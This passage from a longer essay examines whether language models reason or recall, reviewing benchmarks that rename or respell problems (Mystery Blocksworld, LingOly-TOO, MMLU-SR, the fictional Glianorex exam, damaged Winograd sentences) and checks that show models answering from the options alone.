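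Renaming doesn't affect a planner, but this is not much of an achievement, because the program uses names only to check whether two of them are the same. The labels "on" and "b6e9q4r60gagvdcn" work equally well, and the program never confuses two labels or loses track of what each one stands for. A language model has to read the labels as tokens and keep them apart while it works. A person also has to keep them apart, and could understand the rules of Mystery Blocksworld but still mix up "province" and "planet" partway through a plan.

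People would also fail the standard on other tasks. In the Wason task of Lampinen and colleagues, the slowest participants did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, and people generally find puzzles harder in unfamiliar symbols. Few would conclude that those participants were not reasoning about the realistic rules. A solver can use names to choose which action to try first, and it is still working out the plan if it then checks the requirements.

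So a modest drop after renaming is compatible with reasoning, but the size of the drop matters. GPT-4 went from 210 solved problems to one or none, and giving it a key to the new names helped little. That drop is far larger than confusing labels would normally cause in a capable solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 245 to 231 needs no special explanation.

A planner is the wrong standard for judging intermediate scores on disguised problems, and human results are available only for the plain version. In the 2023 study, 39 of 50 people found a valid plan for a plain Blocksworld problem, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, but the researchers did not report testing people on the disguised version. Without such a test, it is hard to tell how much of o1-preview's fall from 97.8% to 37.3% is due to a weakness of the model and how much to the normal difficulty of working with strings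 like "tv30k33pzoulq16w".

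## Linguistics puzzles rewritten in an altered spelling

Human scores do exist for disguised linguistics puzzles. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, and swaps around the letters in the foreign words. A model that knows Finnish can no longer read the Finnish, but the grammar can still be worked out from the examples. Working it out is the hard part, since the solver has to find the rules before applying them. A planning problem, by contrast, states what each action does.

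### A puzzle about Turkish

One of the puzzles lists 13 Turkish words with their translations. It also appeared in the North American competition NACLO, under the title *Türkış Delıt*. Each word consists of a stem and an ending. One of the endings means "without", and it has four forms:

| Last vowel of the stem | Ending | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e or i | -siz | isimsiz, "nameless" |
| o or u | -suz | sonsuz, "endless" |
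| ö or ü | -süz | sütsüz, "without milk" |
| a or ı | -sız | parasız, "cashless" |

The vowels pair up by how people pronounce them. For example, the tongue is forward and the lips are spread for "e" and "i", and the tongue is back and the lips are rounded for "o" and "u". The ending takes the vowel that matches the last vowel of the stem, a pattern called vowel harmony. The first question is to find the two words in the list that break this rule, "ikbalsiz" (unsuccessful) and "takatsiz" (lacking strength). According to NACLO's official solution, their stems are probably not of Turkish origin.

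A pupil who has never heard Turkish can solve all this from the 13 words, but a model that knows the language can translate "milkman" without using them. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) describes a likely case of such recall in another language. In a puzzle about the Georgian alphabet, one place name spells "Sakartvelo", the Georgian name for Georgia. OpenAI's o1 apparently worked out "Sakartvelo" and then converted it to "Georgia", which the letters don't spell.

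An earlier benchmark, *LINGOLY*, tried to limit such knowledge by using more than 90 languages, most of them low-resource, meaning that little text in them is available for training. But as training data grow, they increasingly include these languages, so Khouja and colleagues altered the text itself.

### Swapping letters without breaking the puzzle

The new spelling uses the same letters as the old one in different places. A combination that stands for one sound, such as "sh" in English, counts as a single unit. The program looks for the longest match first to avoid splitting these units.

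A careless swap of letters can ruin a puzzle. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to rearrange the eight Turkish vowels, but only 4! × 2<sup>4</sup> = 384 keep the four pairs in the table together, because the pairs can be reordered in 4! ways and the two vowels in each pair can also swap. Khouja and colleagues say that without the pairs the puzzle would be much harder and possibly unsolvable. For example, one question involves two exceptions. Four of the stems have "a" as their last vowel. Two of these take an ending with "ı" (the words for "forester" and "cashless") and two take an ending with "i" (the exceptions). A solver can identify the exceptions because "a" sounds more like "ı" than like "i". If the program had shuffled the vowels freely, the four stems might share the letter "ö", with "u" following in two words and "e" in the other two. The pronunciation notes in the puzzle would then be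 useless or misleading. A very clever solver might still notice that each of the other three ending vowels goes with exactly two stem vowels, and guess by symmetry.

Each puzzle needed its own list of permitted spelling swaps, written by someone who knew the solution. In a Somali puzzle, "t" turns into "d", "dh" or "sh" next to certain sounds, so these four stay unchanged, while "q", "c" and "x" may be swapped only with one another. Words that help solvers get started also keep their spelling. In a puzzle about Taa, for example, many contestants began by guessing that "bòkòsè" meant "box". Names of people and gods stay the same, but the name of the language becomes "Language X". Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the rewritten puzzles and confirmed that the same steps still led to the answers.

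Even so, at least one version did not come out as described. Inspect Evals' *LingOly* page, the documentation for a public program that runs the benchmark, prints the Turkish puzzle in an altered spelling. It is easy to line up with the original:

| Meaning | Turkish | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| nameless | isimsiz | ıpırpıb |
| without milk | sütsüz | pıspıb |
| endless | sonsuz | pölpüb |
| cashless | parasız | semepib |

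The altered spelling turns both "i" and "ü" into "ı". Elsewhere in the list, it turns both "e" and "ö" into "a" and merges some consonants. As in the "chien" problem, two things end up with one name. The questions can still be answered, and the exceptions are still the same two words, but the solver now has to explain three forms of the ending instead of four. If anything, this makes the altered puzzle slightly easier, so it cannot explain a lower score. However, drop premise 1, that the reasoning steps are unchanged, is not strictly true of this item.

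### Three ways of scoring

The benchmark has 82 problems. They contain 1,005 sub-questions in the original spelling, and 6,995 in total when up to six altered spellings of each problem are included. An answer must match the official one exactly. Partial credit would reward a model for copying a word from the puzzle and attaching the wrong ending.

Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the share of a question's sub-questions that a model gets right in the original spelling, and *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>6</sub> the shares in the altered ones. The three scores for the question are

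original = *s*<sub>0</sub>

obfuscated = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s*<sub>6</sub>) / 6

worst permutation = the lowest *s* in any spelling.

Each is then averaged over the questions in a problem and over the 82 problems.

The best models score about 0.59 on the original puzzles. The best score on the altered versions is 0.48, by GPT-5, which is about 0.11 lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 0.44 on the altered puzzles when it reasons in writing first and 0.30 when it doesn't. o3-mini scores 0.31 with a large allowance for reasoning and 0.13 with a small one. GPT-5's score on the altered puzzles falls from 0.81 on the easiest, which are meant for the youngest contestants, to about 0.31 on those from the second round of the competition.

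GPT-5's worst-permutation score is 0.29, which Khouja and colleagues take as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. The score is hard to interpret because any solver that makes occasional mistakes will have a lowest score below its average, even if spelling makes no difference to it. GPT-5 also returned nothing for 225 of the 6,995 sub-questions, and one empty reply can lower a question's worst score. A fairer comparison would be with the worst of six attempts at the original spelling. Still, 0.29 is far higher than luck would produce. A model with an independent 48% chance on every attempt would get a one-part question right in all six altered spellings only 0.48<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.2% of the time, so GPT-5 solves much of what it can solve regardless of how the words are spelled.

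Inspect Evals repeated the test on three older models in June 2025 and found similar gaps. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 0.358 to 0.196, compared with a fall from 0.314 to 0.156 on the benchmark's own leaderboard.

### Taking the examples away

*LINGOLY* had introduced a control for knowledge, which is to remove the examples from the puzzle and ask the questions anyway. No one can deduce Turkish grammar from nothing, so any right answers beyond lucky guesses must come from memory of the puzzle or knowledge of the language. Khouja and colleagues tried this with two models, using 30 altered spellings for each problem:

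| Type of answer | Share of answers | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, altered | Llama 3.3 70B, original | Llama 3.3 70B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| A digit | 13.9% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| A single character | 14% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Yes or no | 0.6% | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Other | 71.6% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The paper's text attributes the two overall scores on altered puzzles to the wrong models. Both models score about 0.01 on hard-to-guess answers in the altered spelling. With the original spelling, GPT-4o sometimes just translated. When asked for "A doctor went to Wales", it gave the correct Welsh, "Aeth meddyg i Gymru", without having seen any examples.

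This is good evidence for success premise 2 on the altered puzzles, since stored knowledge by itself gives almost none of the answers. Changing the spelling lowers GPT-4o's score by 6 points without examples and, on the leaderboard figures, by 15.8 points with them, so direct translation could account for less than half of the gap.

The rest may not be due to unfamiliarity, because prior knowledge can also help a model use the examples. A model with a little Turkish may be unable to say "moulder" unprompted, but it may recognise the endings in the examples and need only a reminder of how they work. Removing all the examples also removes this help.

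Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, therefore removed only one example at a time. They used 53 puzzles from the same olympiad in the original spelling, and chose the example with words that appeared in no other example and were needed for the most questions. By this criterion, 46 of the puzzles had at least one question that could no longer be answered. They told three models from 2026 to reply "N/A" to such questions, but the models rarely did. Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether the shortened puzzles were solvable. In 21 puzzles, it called a shortened version unsolvable but scored at least as well on it as on the complete puzzle, and in seven of these it scored higher. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 0.70 to 0.90.

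This evidence is limited. The scores are for whole puzzles, most of whose questions were unaffected by the deletion, and each model had one attempt, so some of the rises may be chance. Some of the affected questions may also have remained answerable from the other examples. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains "hoti", meaning "is", and two questions depend on it. One asks for a translation of "rājo gāmassa devo hoti". The puzzle supplies the words for "king", "village" and "god", and another example shows how to form "the minister's". Without the "hoti" example, a solver can still work out "The king is the village's god", conclude that "hoti" means "is", and use it in the other question. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that such inference is possible and do not claim to have separated it from memory. Deleting examples from puzzles in an altered spelling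 would be more informative, because a model could not then supply the missing word from its knowledge of the language.

### What the new spelling cost people

The strange look of the altered words might by itself lower scores. To measure this effect, Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 people online, all of whom had a university degree and spoke only English. The researchers gave each person up to 45 minutes to solve one of six easy puzzles, randomly assigning half the people to the original spelling and half to an altered one. They had reworded the puzzles so that a web search would not find the answers.

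| Puzzle | Original spelling | Altered spelling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warlpiri | 39.9% | 44.6% | +4.8 |
| Umbrian | 18.7% | 11.5% | −7.1 |
| Kabyle | 27.7% | 12.0% | −15.7 |
| Tariana | 7.1% | 0.0% | −7.1 |
| Ligurian | 22.9% | 24.8% | +1.9 |
| Amele | 15.0% | 3.3% | −11.7 |
| All | 21.7% | 16.0% | −5.7 |

The loss of 5.7 points contradicts drop premise 2. These people had no knowledge of Kabyle or Amele that the altered spelling could hide, and the steps to the answer were the same, yet they did worse. They also spent somewhat less time on the altered puzzles, and the researchers suspect that the odd-looking words discouraged them. A smaller part of the loss may be due to knowledge. The Umbrian puzzle includes Latin words such as "populum" and "urbs", which remind an English speaker of "population" and "urban", but only in their normal spelling.

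According to the paper, reasoning models lost about as much as people did on these six puzzles. If so, memory isn't needed to explain their drop. But the comparison is uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of averages for all models on these puzzles. One part reports 45% before the spelling change and 37% after it, while an appendix reports 27.8% and 15.0%, perhaps from a different set of models. By the appendix's figures, the models lost 12.8 points, more than twice as much as people.

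The human figure is uncertain. After adjusting for which puzzles people got, the researchers estimate the drop in scores at 5.8 points, with a standard error of 3.07. The 95% confidence interval is 5.8 ± 6.0, or from about zero to 12 points. A drop in that range could account for anywhere from none to all of the best model's gap on the full benchmark.

Point losses are also hard to compare when the starting scores differ so much. Relative to their original scores, people lost 26%, the models in the appendix lost 46%, and the best models on the full benchmark lost about 19%. Only half of the participants scored above 9.2%, the average for random answers. Experienced contestants might lose more or less than these beginners did. One of the two medallists who checked the puzzles thought the altered ones were marginally harder, and the other thought they would make no difference to a newcomer.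 Both found the altered puzzles disorienting because they knew the original spellings.

### Is the tokeniser to blame?

A tokeniser's vocabulary is built from letter sequences that are common in ordinary text, so a frequent Finnish word may be only one or two tokens. Respelling splits it into fragments that the model has rarely seen together. The gap in scores could therefore come from how the puzzle is tokenised, rather than from a failure of reasoning or a loss of knowledge in the usual sense.

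Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya-23-35B, an open model designed for 23 languages. They ran the puzzles with the usual tokens, then with dashes between the letters of the foreign words, and then with each letter as a separate token.

| | Usual tokens | Dashes | Single letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original spelling | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Altered spelling | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| Gap | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

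Neither way of splitting the words raised a score, and the researchers conclude that tokenisation alone does not drive the gap. The results clearly support this for Aya and these two remedies. If bad tokens were all that held the model back on altered puzzles, splitting words into single letters should have helped, but it lowered the scores.

The bottom row, however, suggests that the advantage of the original spelling depends on the model seeing words in their usual pieces. With dashes, the gap almost disappears because the score on the original puzzles falls to 0.051, about the same as the score on altered puzzles with the usual tokens. Breaking up the familiar tokens lowered the score nearly as much as changing the spelling did. The usual pieces could help because they are easy to process or because the model uses them to retrieve what it knows about the language, and the experiment cannot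 distinguish between these explanations. The split text also produced more replies that the scoring program could not process, around 290 out of 10,765 compared with 32.

Aya is a poor subject for this test. It got fewer than one answer in ten right under the best conditions, which left little room for a remedy to show a benefit or for a gap to appear. Separating the letters will not help a model that cannot find the rule. GPT-5 often does find the rule, and a reasoning model can spell out a word letter by letter if the tokens are unhelpful, so the objection might matter less for strong models. It might instead matter more, because their scores have further to fall. Aya's results provide little evidence either way.

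Other evidence suggests that how words are divided matters in these puzzles. Majmudar and Filatova cite *UNVEILING* (2025) as finding that models solve more of them when the text marks the boundaries between stems and endings. These marks also give the solver part of the analysis, so tokenization does not explain all of the improvement. Experimenters who invent words can choose pronounceable ones that split into ordinary tokens, but those who build benchmarks from real languages have less choice.

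### Five problems that nobody had published

None of the controls so far rules out the possibility that models remember the answers, since the original puzzles and their solutions are on the olympiad's website. The researchers ruled this out for five problems from the 2025 competition, which they obtained before publication.

| Model | Original | Altered | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 20% |
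| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 44% |
| o3-mini (large allowance) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% |

All four models did worse in the altered spelling. The problems were harder than average, so the models had fewer points to lose, but GPT-4o lost a share of its score similar to its loss on the full benchmark, which the leaderboard figures imply was 50%. Five problems are too few for a precise estimate, and o3-mini's two-point difference means little on its own.

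The models cannot have memorised answers to puzzles that were not yet public, so memorised answers did not cause these gaps. Either the new spelling stopped the models from using their knowledge of the language, or its unfamiliarity made the puzzles harder, or both. A researcher who saw only the two scores could easily have taken the drop as evidence of contamination. Memorised answers may well contribute to the gap on the published puzzles, but the gap is the same relative size on the unpublished ones.

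### Well-known languages and lucky spellings

The loss from respelling depends heavily on which language the puzzle is about, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the only cause. Respelling lowered the models' average score by 59 points on both a Japanese and a Finnish puzzle and by 57 on an Italian one, several times the typical loss. Khouja and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of people who speak the language. The relationship was statistically significant at the two hardest levels, for both reasoning models and others. They suggest that models guess when they cannot work out a hard puzzle, and guess better in a language they have read a lot of.

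This is the best evidence in the study that lost knowledge accounts for part of the gap. It fits the multilingual wug test described earlier, where models did better on invented words in languages with more speakers. But speaker numbers are only a rough guide to the amount of training text (Latin has plenty of text and no native speakers). They are also confounded with tokenization, since respelling moves Finnish from familiar tokens to unfamiliar ones, while a language with a few thousand speakers was split into unfamiliar tokens to begin with. The trend shows that earlier exposure to a language helps, but not whether the help comes from knowing its words and grammar or merely from having convenient tokens for them.

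Comparing altered versions of a single puzzle shows the effect of unfamiliarity more clearly, because all of them hide the language. Scores still varied between these versions. In a few puzzles, including one about Navajo and one about Tadaksahak, a language of West Africa, some altered spellings produced higher scores than the original. Knowledge of the language cannot explain these increases. Either they were due to chance, or some spellings make a pattern easier to spot. By the same reasoning, other spellings could make a pattern harder to spot, which may account for part of the average loss.

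The researchers gave four models the altered versions of two puzzles, along with a written guide to the solution. The guide raised the average score from 0.66 to 0.76, so finding the rules was part of the difficulty. Even with the guide, the models still got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

### Stronger models on unseen puzzles

Models have improved at these puzzles since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada et al., 2026) tested newer models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which were confidential until the contest. Members of the olympiad's jury graded some of the solutions by the rules they use for contestants. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, above the 70 needed for a gold medal, and would have come fourth among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

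These problems were in their normal spelling, so the scores are not comparable with GPT-5's 0.48, but they do bear on the success argument. Success premise 1 is as secure as it can be, because nobody had published the problems. Premise 2 is less certain because the languages are real, though there is little about them to learn. Two of them, Central Alaskan Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye, each have less than a megabyte of text in large web collections. In a four-option quiz, Claude Opus 4.8 identified real words of the five languages 52.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the open model Kimi K2.6. Yet Claude scored 75.1 on the puzzles by automatic marking and Kimi scored 45.2, so Claude's lead did not come from a larger vocabulary.

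Sánchez and colleagues also removed the names of the languages and all background about them, then retested seven models. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 3.0 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15.2 to a gain of 10.0. The other models' changes ranged from a loss of 11.7 to a gain of 7.4, and none was statistically significant. With intervals this wide, the test could have missed a moderate effect. The words also kept their normal spelling, so the models could still use any they knew.

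One of the five problems, on Yélî Dnye, became significantly harder without the names. Six of the seven models did worse on it, with an average loss of 5.8 points. This drop does not necessarily show that the models had used prior knowledge of the language, because the name that the researchers deleted as background was also a clue. "Dnye" means "language", and one of the questions asks for a translation of "nkéli dnye", the English language. Deleting the name would therefore have made the problem harder even for a solver with no outside knowledge.

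## Multiple-choice questions with invented terms

Most linguistics puzzles require a written answer, but a multiple-choice exam already lists the right one, which affects what invented words can show. Studies using invented words in these exams found two results that seem to conflict. Models did worse on real exam questions when the terms were renamed, as if they had never understood the material. Yet models scored far above chance on an exam about an imaginary gland they had never read about.

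### Exam questions with the terms renamed

MMLU is a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-SR*, replaced key terms in its questions with arbitrary words and supplied a definition for each. Here is one of the items, with the definitions shortened:

| | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Enzyme assay can be used to identify carriers of: | Hat (a laboratory technique that measures enzyme activity) can be used to identify carriers of: |
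| A | Cystic fibrosis | Bard (an inherited disorder with thick, sticky mucus) |
| B | Fragile X syndrome | Jump (intellectual disability due to a mutation in the FMR1 gene) |
| C | Oculocutaneous albinism | Zelly (an inherited lack of melanin) |
| D | Tay-Sachs disease | Dummy (a rare genetic disorder that destroys nerve cells) |

The answer is D, because people with Tay-Sachs disease lack a particular enzyme.

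The benchmark has three versions. One renames terms only in the question, another only in the options, and the third in both. These are the average scores of the seven models tested:

| Model | Original | Question renamed | Options renamed | Both renamed | Total loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 79.2% | 75.7% | 69.5% | 15.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 69.4% | 13.8 |
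| GPT-4o mini | 77.1% | 71.0% | 65.5% | 58.5% | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.5% | 71.2% | 60.2% | 57.6% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 68.6% | 64.5% | 58.6% | 54.6% | 14.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.7% | 61.6% | 52.0% | 45.9% | 21.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 59.5% | 51.0% | 46.5% | 18.6 |

These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Renaming the options lowered every model's score more than renaming the question did. Wang and colleagues suggest that familiar options help a model guess what a renamed question is about, and that options are short and provide little context of their own.

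They conclude that the models understood the material poorly. They argue that someone who understands a concept should do just as well when it has another name, if the definition is clear.

These questions still require recall, so they are not strictly nonsense-word items. The answer does not follow from what the question states, and a solver has to know what causes Tay-Sachs disease. Most of the new names are also real words, such as "hat" and "jump", so the questions mainly use deceptive renaming. A perfect score would show only that a model can recall facts from a description, not that it can reason without recall.

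### Problems with the definitions

The renamed item is harder for reasons unrelated to medicine. It is several times as long, and the solver has to work out five descriptions before starting on the original question. This would slow down a human expert too. Wang and colleagues report no human scores, so we can't tell how much of the drop in score would also occur in people. In the linguistics study, respelling the words was enough to lower people's scores by nearly six points.

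The definition of Tay-Sachs disease is also too vague. It doesn't mention the enzyme that patients lack, which is the reason for the answer, and it fits other diseases about as well. ChatGPT-4 recognised the other three disorders but mistook this one for Huntington's disease. The renamed question contains less information than the original, so it violates drop premise 1, that the reasoning steps are unchanged. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all 28,676 definitions, and people corrected about 4.2% of them.

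However, the vague definition does not fully explain ChatGPT-4's mistake. It chose cystic fibrosis on the grounds that enzyme assays can identify carriers. When only the question was renamed, it had rejected cystic fibrosis because doctors diagnose the disease mainly with genetic tests and sweat tests. ChatGPT-4 could produce the fact that rules out this option but did not use it here. This gives some support to Wang and colleagues' interpretation, but it is only one example.

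Another version of this item paired the disease names with the wrong definitions. ChatGPT-4 identified Tay-Sachs disease as the answer, then picked the option with that name, even though the item gave that name the definition of fragile X syndrome. It had detected the mismatch and "corrected" the definition.

The results for one subject, "moral scenarios", suggest a different problem. Its answer options had little content to define, so the researchers used substitutions such as "Jack" for "True" and "Luck" for "False". With only the options renamed, GPT-4o's score dropped from 81.3% to 14.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 76.0% to 19.9%. Random guessing would score 25%, so these results suggest a systematic mix-up, either by the models or in the renamed options. This subject accounts for 44% of GPT-4o's loss on the 13 humanities subjects in this version.

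Wang and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation for the lower scores, a lack of warning that words would be redefined. When they told Gemini 1.0 Pro in advance that some words would have arbitrary meanings, its average scores changed by less than a point. A further control would be to add the definitions but keep the original terms. If scores still fell, the cause would be the extra text rather than the new names.

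Real synonyms avoid these problems because they need no definition. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which switching between the generic and brand names of drugs lowered models' scores by up to 10%. This is better evidence that models depend on particular words, and the drop is smaller than most on MMLU-SR.

### An exam on an imaginary gland

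Griot and colleagues built an exam about a fictional organ called the Glianorex. A physician invented the organ and wrote a brief description of its discovery, anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this description into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The two models then wrote 488 four-option questions from their textbooks and translated them into French. The models were instructed to write very complicated questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

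The researchers gave the questions to 14 models without the textbooks. Since nobody can know anything about the Glianorex without reading about it, one might expect scores of around 25%. The models averaged 65.7% in English and 61.8% in French. These are some of the English results:

| Model | Questions by GPT-4 Turbo | Questions by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 72% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 72% | 73% |
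| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65% | 69% |
| Meerkat 7B | 66% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 54% |

Two physicians each answered 100 of the English questions and scored 27%. They said the questions relied on made-up terms and they had mostly guessed. With so few questions, their true rate could be between about 18% and 36%, still far below the models' scores.

In one example, a model could find the answer by matching the treatments to the patient's problems. A 45-year-old man has mood swings and tremors. He works night shifts, gets little exercise, eats processed food low in micronutrients and drinks alcohol. The model has to choose what his doctor should do. The right option deals with his problems one by one: a supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol, a "circadian alignment strategy" and stress management. Another option covers only diet and alcohol, and the other two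 involve surgery and a transplant.

A solver needs some general medical sense to choose this option, but no knowledge of the Glianorex. The question is entirely new, so success premise 1 holds, but premise 2 fails because a solver can answer from stored knowledge about ordinary words such as "night shifts". Puzzlingly, the physicians did not benefit from such clues. Perhaps this question is unusually easy, or they gave up when they saw the unfamiliar terms.

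GPT-4 Turbo did no better on its own questions than on Claude's, so recognising its own style cannot explain its score. The models may still share habits that help them with each other's questions. Practice on exams also seems to have helped in English. Meerkat, a version of Mistral 7B further trained only on medical multiple-choice questions, beat Mistral on both sets of English questions but did no better in French.

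Models that did well on the Glianorex questions also tended to do well on MedQA, a benchmark of real medical exam questions. Scores on one accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores on the other. Griot and colleagues infer that progress on medical benchmarks may partly reflect better pattern recognition. But a more capable model could do better on both exams for different reasons, with more medical knowledge helping on MedQA and better inferences helping on the Glianorex questions.

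### Clues in the options

To find out where the answers came from, Griot and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V3, a 2025 model, only the options. Its average score over the two languages was 46.5%, compared with 70.1% when it also saw the questions. The options alone thus accounted for nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

One of the French questions contains a clue of this kind. Each option combines a diagnostic method, a hormone and a treatment:

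| Option | Method | Hormone | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C-ELIS | Nocturnin | Drugs |
| B | Synaptic tests | Somnolabilin | Lifestyle changes |
| C | C-ELIS | Somnolabilin | Drugs |
| D | Sleep recordings | Nocturnin | Chronotherapy |

People who write such questions often make the wrong answers by changing parts of the right one, so the parts of the right answer tend to recur. Here every part of A and C appears in two options, while the methods and treatments in B and D appear only once. The correct answer is C, so guessing between A and C without knowing what any of the words mean would double the chance of being right to 50%.

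Length can be another clue, because question writers may add detail to the right option to make it indisputable. Length does not seem to explain DeepSeek-V3's results, since the options it chose were not significantly longer or shorter than the rest. Wording may have mattered more. The model's written reasoning included the claim that very specific answers are often correct in exams, and it favoured one option for looking the most "constructed". In other cases, the model applied facts about real autoimmune diseases or made up facts about the Glianorex. Such explanations do not necessarily describe how a model reached its answer, and asking for them barely changed the score.

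### Winograd sentences with the important parts missing

An earlier experiment had shown that a model could still answer test questions after the text it was supposed to need was removed. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large" and "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too small." "It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Working this out should take common sense about objects and containers.

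In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed parts of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large". One version removed both candidate answers, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on Winogrande, a large collection of similar items, and then had it choose between "the trophy" and "the suitcase" for each version. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

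| Test set | Complete sentence | Candidates removed | Pronoun part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd schemas | 89.7% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| Winogrande | 71.5% | 53.1% | 53.1% |

RoBERTa did clearly better than guessing on original Winograd schemas that had been altered so they no longer made sense. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the schemas contain accidental clues. Winogrande has far fewer of these clues, probably because its creators used an algorithm to filter them out.

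One item says that Sam broke both ankles and is walking with crutches, but that in a month or so "they should be unnecessary". RoBERTa got this item and its twin right in both damaged forms. Crutches are much more likely than ankles to become unnecessary, so the first part of the sentence isn't needed to work out what "they" means. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya gives a similar example, in which a storm blows a tree onto a roof and "it" has to be either removed or repaired. People write far more often about repairing roofs than about repairing trees.

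Elazar and colleagues expected people to fail on the damaged sentences but did not test this. In these two examples, people would probably succeed, for much the same reason as the model. RoBERTa's score shows that some items can be answered without relating the two halves of the sentence, which was the ability they were meant to test. It therefore does not show that the model used clues only a machine could find. The trophy item is so well known that RoBERTa may have memorised it instead, and the researchers found some evidence that it had.

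They also suggest stricter scoring, in which a model gets a point only if it answers both sentences of a pair correctly. A model that always picks the same candidate then scores zero, because the right answer changes from one sentence to the other. RoBERTa's score on the complete original schemas fell from 89.7% to 79.4% under this rule. With the candidates removed, it scored 40.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

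### How much the options reveal in ordinary exams

Showing the options without the question has since become a common check on benchmarks. It is the counterpart of asking linguistics questions without the examples. Since tests have different numbers of options, it helps to put the results on one scale:

share = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

If a solver knows some answers and guesses the rest at random from four options, the share it knows is (score − 25) / 75, where the score is a percentage. This share is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. On the Glianorex exam, DeepSeek-V3 scored 46.5% from the options alone, which gives (46.5 − 25) / 75 ≈ 29%.

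In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Chance | Score | Share above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
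| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. The trained model did slightly better on it than on MMLU, even though the extra options should have made guessing less useful. Wrong options written by a language model apparently differ in style from right ones taken from human exams. The same may be true of HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up selection of HellaSwag items, chosen partly because untrained models could not easily answer them from the options. After training, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

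These figures measure how many clues the options contain, not how much models rely on them in a normal exam. Without special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown only the options, and a model that also sees the question may not need the clues.

Models can also use reasoning to answer correctly without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and the models beat the simplest baseline in 11 of 12 cases. To check for memorisation, they showed the models the question with the correct answer repeated in all four positions. A model that had memorised the correct letter would still choose it, but the models did little or no better than the baseline. This check would not detect a model that had memorised the answer's text. In another test, the models first guessed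 the missing question and then answered it, which worked about as well as choosing directly.

Newer models are better at choosing the right option without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models this way on three benchmarks, and all of them did well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. The researchers read 180 of the models' written explanations. Some relied on superficial features, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements or worked out what the question must have been. On ARC, the questions they guessed matched the original 83% of the time when they chose the right option, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong one.

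For this reason, Balepur and colleagues argue that success without the question is not always a flaw. Reconstructing a question from four answers is impressive. But the benchmarks have been public for years, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions, so reconstruction may involve partial recall. Even if it doesn't, it is a different ability from the one the exam is supposed to measure, so a high score still doesn't establish that a model knows science.

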